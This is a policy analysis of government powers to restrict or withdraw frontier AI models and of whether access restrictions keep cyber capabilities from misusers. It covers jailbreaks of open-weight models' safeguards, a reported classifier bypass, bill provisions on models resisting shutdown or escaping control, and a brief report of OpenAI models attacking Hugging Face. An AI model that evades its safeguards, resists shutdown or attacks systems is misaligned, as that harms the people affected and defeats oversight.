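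The repair didn't technically require a shutdown, because a developer can replace a classifier while the model stays online, as Anthropic did in August with its biology safeguards. If the danger seemed too great to wait, Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime and left Fable 5 available for everything else. No published account mentions either side proposing this.

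It is harder to judge whether the shutdown was needed to make Anthropic act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. But if Anthropic's timeline is right, it had 90 minutes, too little time to train and test a classifier. Its only real options that afternoon were to withdraw the model or refuse. The government could have tested whether the company was willing to fix the problem by giving it a few days to do so and issuing the order only if it missed the deadline.

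The pressure probably sped up Anthropic's commitments. Lutnick mentioned the company's promise to work on release standards in the same passage of his 26 June letter as the decision to ease the controls, and Anthropic had a strong reason to promise more because it had just lost its best product. But much of what it promised wasn't new. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, had shown them Fable 5 before the launch, and had spent ten weeks discussing the approach in the June executive order with officials. It describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The dedicated teams, the computing power and the duty to report jailbreaks seem most likely to have come from the dispute.

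One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. Kessler made a similar point at the July hearing. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary process, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

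## What legal powers do governments have over model access?

Congress has never passed a law on when the US government may take an AI model offline. The Commerce Department used export law to take one offline in June 2026. Otherwise, officials have relied on requests that companies can, at least formally, refuse. The European Union and China have AI laws that let authorities keep a model off the market. This table ranks the powers from mildest to strongest.

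| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing (US, UK) | An agreement with the developer | The developer | None needed | Routine |
| State disclosure laws (California, New York) | The size of the model and the developer | The state enforces the rules in court | The courts | California's is in force; New York's starts in 2027 |
| June 2 executive order (US) | Advanced cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA | Formally, the developer | None, since nothing in it binds the developer | In use, but how voluntary it is remains in dispute |
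| Requests to limit customers (US) | Officials' security concerns | Formally, the developer | None | GPT-5.6 |
| Export licence (US) | National security or foreign policy grounds | Commerce Department | Very limited | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Approval before launch (China) | A public service that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Administrative review or the courts, in principle | Routine |
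| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (EU) | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | Apparently none |

### Voluntary testing and state disclosure laws

CAISI and AISI test models with developers' permission. Neither can demand access or delay a model's release if the results are bad. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Energy Department testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but the bill hasn't become law.

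California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let California vet a model, limit its users or order it offline. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

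New York's RAISE Act was stronger than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025, because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws can help a government find out about a dangerous model, but neither gives it the power to block access to that model.

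### The June 2 executive order

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

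A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

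The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that this ruled out what some officials had called an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's classification can't appeal under the order, though it can decline to take part.

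*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Officials could later make that system compulsory.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government approved

The framework was still unfinished on 26 June, when OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI didn't name them.

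OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted a phased release because Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. But the company didn't want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", and expected wider access within weeks.

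The request left OpenAI with no order to challenge and no published standard to meet. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks by then, and any developer could see that refusing might get its own model taken offline. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

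In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that this was becoming the rule, citing two people familiar with the matter. One said that when companies release future models to selected partners, the government would have to explicitly approve each partner. It would do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners.

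A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases. The official said that any testing or meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

That describes the June 2 order accurately but conflicts with what other officials had said and done. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had posted on X that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. There is good evidence that the government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. The evidence that it planned to do so for every future model is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources.

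The order describes the clearinghouse as a way to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and gives it no role in choosing a model's customers. By September, the administration had narrowed its implementation of Gold Eagle, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). But the federal government remained involved in releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes required approval before release as the administration's "current approach" in December. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring such audits.

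### Export licences and Chinese approvals

An export licence requirement is legally binding, and the Commerce Department can impose one on a single company overnight by private letter, as it did with Fable 5. The company has few ways to challenge it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law businesses normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. The requirement covers only foreign users, so it can cut off Americans' access to a model only indirectly.

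China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices review and approve a model before the public can use it, and they have registered hundreds of models. They can also suspend a service that breaks the rules or order changes to it.

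These reviews cover different dangers from the American ones. They focus on what a model writes, including on political subjects, so approval is weak evidence that a model won't help with a cyberattack. The rules also exempt research and services that aren't open to the Chinese public. A Chinese company may therefore need permission to offer a chatbot to the public in China even when anyone in the United States can download the same model's weights.

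### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the most explicit power over frontier models. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

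The Commission would normally proceed in steps:

1. The AI Office, part of the Commission, asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if independent experts warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make such promises binding and close the case.
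4. The Commission can request measures, up to withdrawal or recall.

The legal threshold is vague. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no separate test for withdrawing a model, only the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, which would have to interpret that condition.

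The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have forced any provider to withdraw a model by early December, which would have been major news, but it could have begun questioning a company without announcing it.

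European law also covers smaller models than the main American bill would. The Act presumes a systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists this broader coverage among the main differences between the European and American approaches. As training becomes more efficient, fixed thresholds will miss a growing number of dangerous models, so the power to designate models individually will matter more.

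Even a recall can't reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The bills in Congress

In October, safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced in July. Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft, which Politico published on 16 October. A third proposal, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on shutdowns. None had become law by early December.

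| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale | An incident that has already occurred |
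| When a judge gets involved | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | Before any order | After the order |
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register and certify themselves | None |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a detailed emergency procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
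2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, based on a written finding, that lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

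An order could apply to particular users or uses. It would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the problem can be fixed, what the developer should fix. In June, Commerce could have restricted only Fable 5's cybersecurity work and told Anthropic how to get the restriction lifted.

The bypass that Amazon reported probably would not have met the bill's threshold. Commerce would have had to explain how the bypass could contribute to a disaster on that scale in a single incident, and officials cited no attack. But Anthropic's best argument, that other models could find the same flaws, would have been weaker under the bill than it is on the company's own severity scale. The bill excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exemption because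 a competitor's safeguards were weak. This keeps the baseline for comparison from rising with every new model.

The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out another export control letter on the same grounds. An administration could have tried to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as a foreign company's access to the model.

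Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to suspend a model, and it would first have to petition a federal court and prove its case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

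Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

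The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is aimed mostly at models that misbehave on their own. It would require large providers to be able to cut off a user or shut down a model. The government could order a shutdown after a model resists one, conceals what it is doing, escapes control, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A criminal's successful jailbreak might meet the last condition, but only after it had caused that much harm, so the government could not order a shutdown over a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody had used.

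The proposals have become stricter since the leak. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills appeared in the first week of December. Hashim and colleagues call these two the strongest so far and consider Trahan's the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, shares the same basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, compulsory evaluations and a power to block models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override closely related state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

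The Senate has had less success reaching a compromise. In September, negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

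### Who should be able to stop a model, and how fast?

The argument for letting an official act before a court does is speed. A court petition gives the developer time to argue, and an attacker may use the model in the meantime. But American judges sometimes issue temporary orders within a day. That may be fast enough for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off at any time, but too slow for an open-weight model, because no order can recall the weights once they are public.

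Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a model taken offline by mistake could stay offline for 45 days before a judge considered anything but a constitutional claim. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the Act they could have ended before Commerce had to rule on a request for a hearing. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at that hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would also run it. This process is still much better for the developer than a private letter with no stated conditions. A fairer version might let a judge review a provisional order within a week while leaving it in force.

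Anthropic's draft protects the developer better. It would require a court to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Calvin objects that it doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the response of Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz thinks small corrections don't address the problem, because Anthropic chose to offer these terms as a starting position.

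Neither officials nor judges are obviously competent to assess a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. The government has expert testers at CAISI and the NSA, but their expertise helps only if the person who decides has to listen to them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security but would let the Secretary overrule that official. Anthropic's draft would leave the question to a judge who would not have to defer to any expert.

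Outside evaluators could help, but developers would choose and hire them under either bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warns that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Licensing reduces that danger because Commerce could revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved unsafe models. But licensing also gives Commerce influence over the evaluators, a drawback for anyone who distrusts the administration.

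Anthropic has reason to distrust the government. The Pentagon blacklisted the company after a contract dispute, and a court later struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, argues that Anthropic now worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous models, under rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach".

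Safety groups see more danger in leaving the companies in charge. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They argued that technology companies have shown they can't be trusted to write their own safety rules.

Both fears are reasonable, and a weak law doesn't remove the risk of political abuse. Officials got what they wanted on GPT-5.6 without any statute on AI models, through a request that no court could review. A law with a clear threshold, written reasons and an early hearing would give the government more formal power than it has now, but companies could cite it when officials ask for more than it allows.

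## Do access restrictions keep capabilities from misusers?

An access restriction fails if people get around it, or if they can do the same harm with another model. Most of the evidence on evasion comes from countries that blocked a chatbot nationwide. Tests of models that anyone can download show how capable the alternatives are.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. It gave economists a rare chance to measure what people do when a popular model suddenly becomes unavailable in one country, although the authority wasn't trying to prevent misuse.

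Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked at Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) and the number of people using Tor. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so the user appears to be there. Tor is free software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers.

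The daily figures covered 25 EU countries from 13 March to 7 April, excluding weekends. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a method called synthetic control to estimate what Italians would have done without the block. They fitted a statistical model of how Italy's figures had moved with those of the other countries before the block, then applied it to the other countries' later figures to predict Italy's. The estimated effect is the difference between the prediction and the real figure.

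| Measure in Italy | Estimated effect of the block |
|---|---|
| Searches about VPNs, first working day | Up 52.2 points |
| Searches about VPNs, average over the first working week | Up 20.6 points |
| Tor users connecting through unlisted "bridges" | Up 9.4 log points, or about 10% |
| Tor users connecting in the ordinary way | No clear change |

Google scales its search figures within each country, so 52 points is a very large jump in VPN searches by Italy's own standards, but it doesn't measure the share of Italians who were looking for a VPN. The jump faded over the next three days. People may have found a VPN and no longer needed to search for one, or they may have given up.

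The Tor figures are harder to interpret than the searches and are weaker evidence. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges because ChatGPT was less likely to block them. But a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, and the website can still recognise Tor traffic.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half on the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Other measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

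Their explanation is that Italian programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then carried on as before. That is plausible, but some may have switched tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout. Programmers could therefore have defeated the restriction by getting around the block or by switching tools, and the GitHub data don't distinguish between the two.

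*Beyond Code* (2025) limits part of its analysis to the first week of Italy's block because too many Italians could have regained access after that. It finds that programmers' productivity fell 8.7% that week, and that searches for VPNs rose.

These were ordinary people, most of whom had little to lose by waiting a month. If many of them were willing to look for a way around a block within one working day, a criminal who expects to make money from a model will probably do the same.

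### The Grok blocks of January 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, which was letting users make sexualised images of real people, often without their consent. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day, according to Reuters' *Malaysia restricts access to Grok AI as backlash over sexualised images widens* (2026). Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, describes these two as the first countries to act against the chatbot over such images.

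ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access to Grok after X, the social network that carries it, agreed to implement safety measures. By that account, none of the blocks lasted much more than two weeks.

They also leaked. On 19 January, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported that people in both countries were still reaching Grok through VPNs and changes to their domain name settings. (The domain name system translates a website's name into a numerical address, and many national blocks work by interfering with that step.)

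On the Thursday before the blocks, Grok's developer, xAI, limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and deters people who would misuse the tool only for fun, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay. Indonesia and Malaysia evidently thought the limit wasn't enough, and blocked Grok anyway.

It isn't clear that harmful output fell, because none of the three governments appears to have published a count of such images from before and after the blocks. A national block is also poorly suited to preventing this harm, since someone in another country could still make a sexualised image of a Malaysian woman and post it where people she knows would see it. Only a change to Grok itself could prevent that, so the blocks were useful mainly as pressure on the company. Any improvement was incomplete, since in July the security company Mindgard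 got graphic sexual images from Grok with a simple prompt.

### False identities and excluded countries

Developers also restrict access themselves. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but the state-sponsored group it caught in 2025 was using Claude Code, and a Chinese company was running dating apps on Claude. The covert platform for life scientists that Anthropic found in May 2026 was in effect a reseller, and its operator returned within days of a ban.

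Different restrictions check different things, and each has its own weakness.

| What the restriction checks | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Location of the connection | VPNs and other relays |
| Identity of the account holder | False documents, resold accounts, stolen keys |
| Membership of an approved organisation | A dishonest employee, or a break-in at the organisation |
| Nothing, because the model is off for everyone | Use of a different model |

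The Italian and Southeast Asian blocks belong in the first row, where evasion is easiest. An outsider can't get access to Mythos 5 with a VPN, so these blocks don't show that a short list of approved organisations would be as easy to evade.

We also can't tell from the known cases how many people a restriction stopped. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, but not the people who never opened one because Claude isn't available in their country.

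### How far behind are open-weight models?

Shutting a model down for everyone leaves misusers no way to reach it except through stolen weights. How much this limits them depends on how capable the next best model is. They could switch to a poorly defended hosted model or to an open-weight model, which no company or government can withdraw.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

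The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 estimate for the research group Epoch AI, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks and performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

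In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tests of a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks.

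The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare models for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so public scores may overstate what open-weight models can do.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
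|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, general ability, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Two leading open-weight models, cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |

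The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon attackers can replace a restricted cyber model. Part of the difference may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, so attackers may not choose the model with the best general score.

Size also limits who can use these models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent computers or use a company that hosts the model. Models that can run at home take longer to catch up with the frontier, but a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that those small enough for a consumer graphics card did so within a year.

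### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do

A gap in months doesn't measure what an attacker can do today. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing centres, examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models, which the centres ran without outer safeguards.

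| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The result for full control is the clearest sign that restricting the top models can still keep some capabilities from attackers. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, higher than GLM-5.2's 24%, and could do some of the work towards an exploit, but it never finished one.

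The network attack result is less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed the attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, once in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). AISI estimates that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. Kimi K3 may cost more, but probably not enough to deter a ransomware gang.

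The simulated network was much easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and its designers had made sure there was a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that once someone directs Kimi K3 to attack and gives it a way into the network, it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. Many small businesses have systems this weakly defended.

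GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. The security research firm Irregular then tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

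Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic restricted it in April. By their account, Mythos Preview's lead over publicly available models lasted about five months. Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3 because it competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's own assessment in September ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

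### Safeguards on downloaded models

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its security controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that it also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

Only the last of these comes with the weights, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

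Misusers may need little or no effort to get past the safeguards on some models. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task in AISI's tests, the testers asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks for the British and American testers.

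Leaving a dangerous ability out of the weights, as Moonshot says it did with exploit writing, is more promising than teaching a model to refuse. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but it might not survive further training by someone trying to restore the ability. The same may be true of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

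### Distillation

Evasion can lead to substitution, because people who get around a restriction can use their access to build a substitute model. They do this through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training their own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, even though the original's weights never leave the developer's servers. It learns to refuse only if the distiller includes refusals in the training data.

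American companies and agencies say that distillation is a large part of how Chinese developers keep up. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, lists action by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, renewed complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation, all within about two months. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 was a copy and attributes the model's improvement to original work on its architecture, including a new training method and a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text).

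佘 adds that Moonshot improved Kimi again in October, after Anthropic had tightened its defences, and calls this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. This is a fair answer to that claim, but it doesn't show that distillation played no part. A company can invent a new architecture and also train on another model's answers, which it may have collected before the defences changed.

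The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose results were uneven, did so badly at writing exploits. The classifiers on an American model may block answers about exploits, so a distiller collects plenty of good programming and very few attacks. If so, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight ones. But the test results would look much the same if Moonshot had never distilled anything and had just put less effort into cybersecurity.

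### Restricting the substitutes

The United States has tried to slow the development of substitute models by limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power. It already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

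The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Slower releases would widen the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier, because the gap grows until the next release. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each new model were two months behind the frontier when it came out. With a release every six months, the gap would range from two to eight months and average five. Yearly releases would raise the maximum to fourteen months and the average to eight.

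Other developers would fill some of that time, including American ones the rule doesn't affect, such as Amazon. The rule also can't restrict access to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded. By early December, the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to see any effect on new models.

A second proposal would restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs worried that American companies would come to depend on the models, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

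Whatever its other merits, such a bar would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because it wouldn't affect criminals who have a copy of GLM-5.3 and don't seek federal contracts. It would also take access away from some defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get similar abilities. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues present this as a head start over attackers, who had to wait for a model like GLM-5.3. Attackers can't use the flaws that companies repair in that time against updated systems, however good their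 models later become.

The value of the head start depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. The share still open after *t* months is then

0.5^(t/2)

After three months, 35% of the flaws would remain, and after six and a half months, about 11% would. Roughly doubling the lead would leave attackers with less than a third as many flaws, so the length of the lead matters. The repair rate is invented, and a real one would slow down as defenders reached old systems that nobody maintains.

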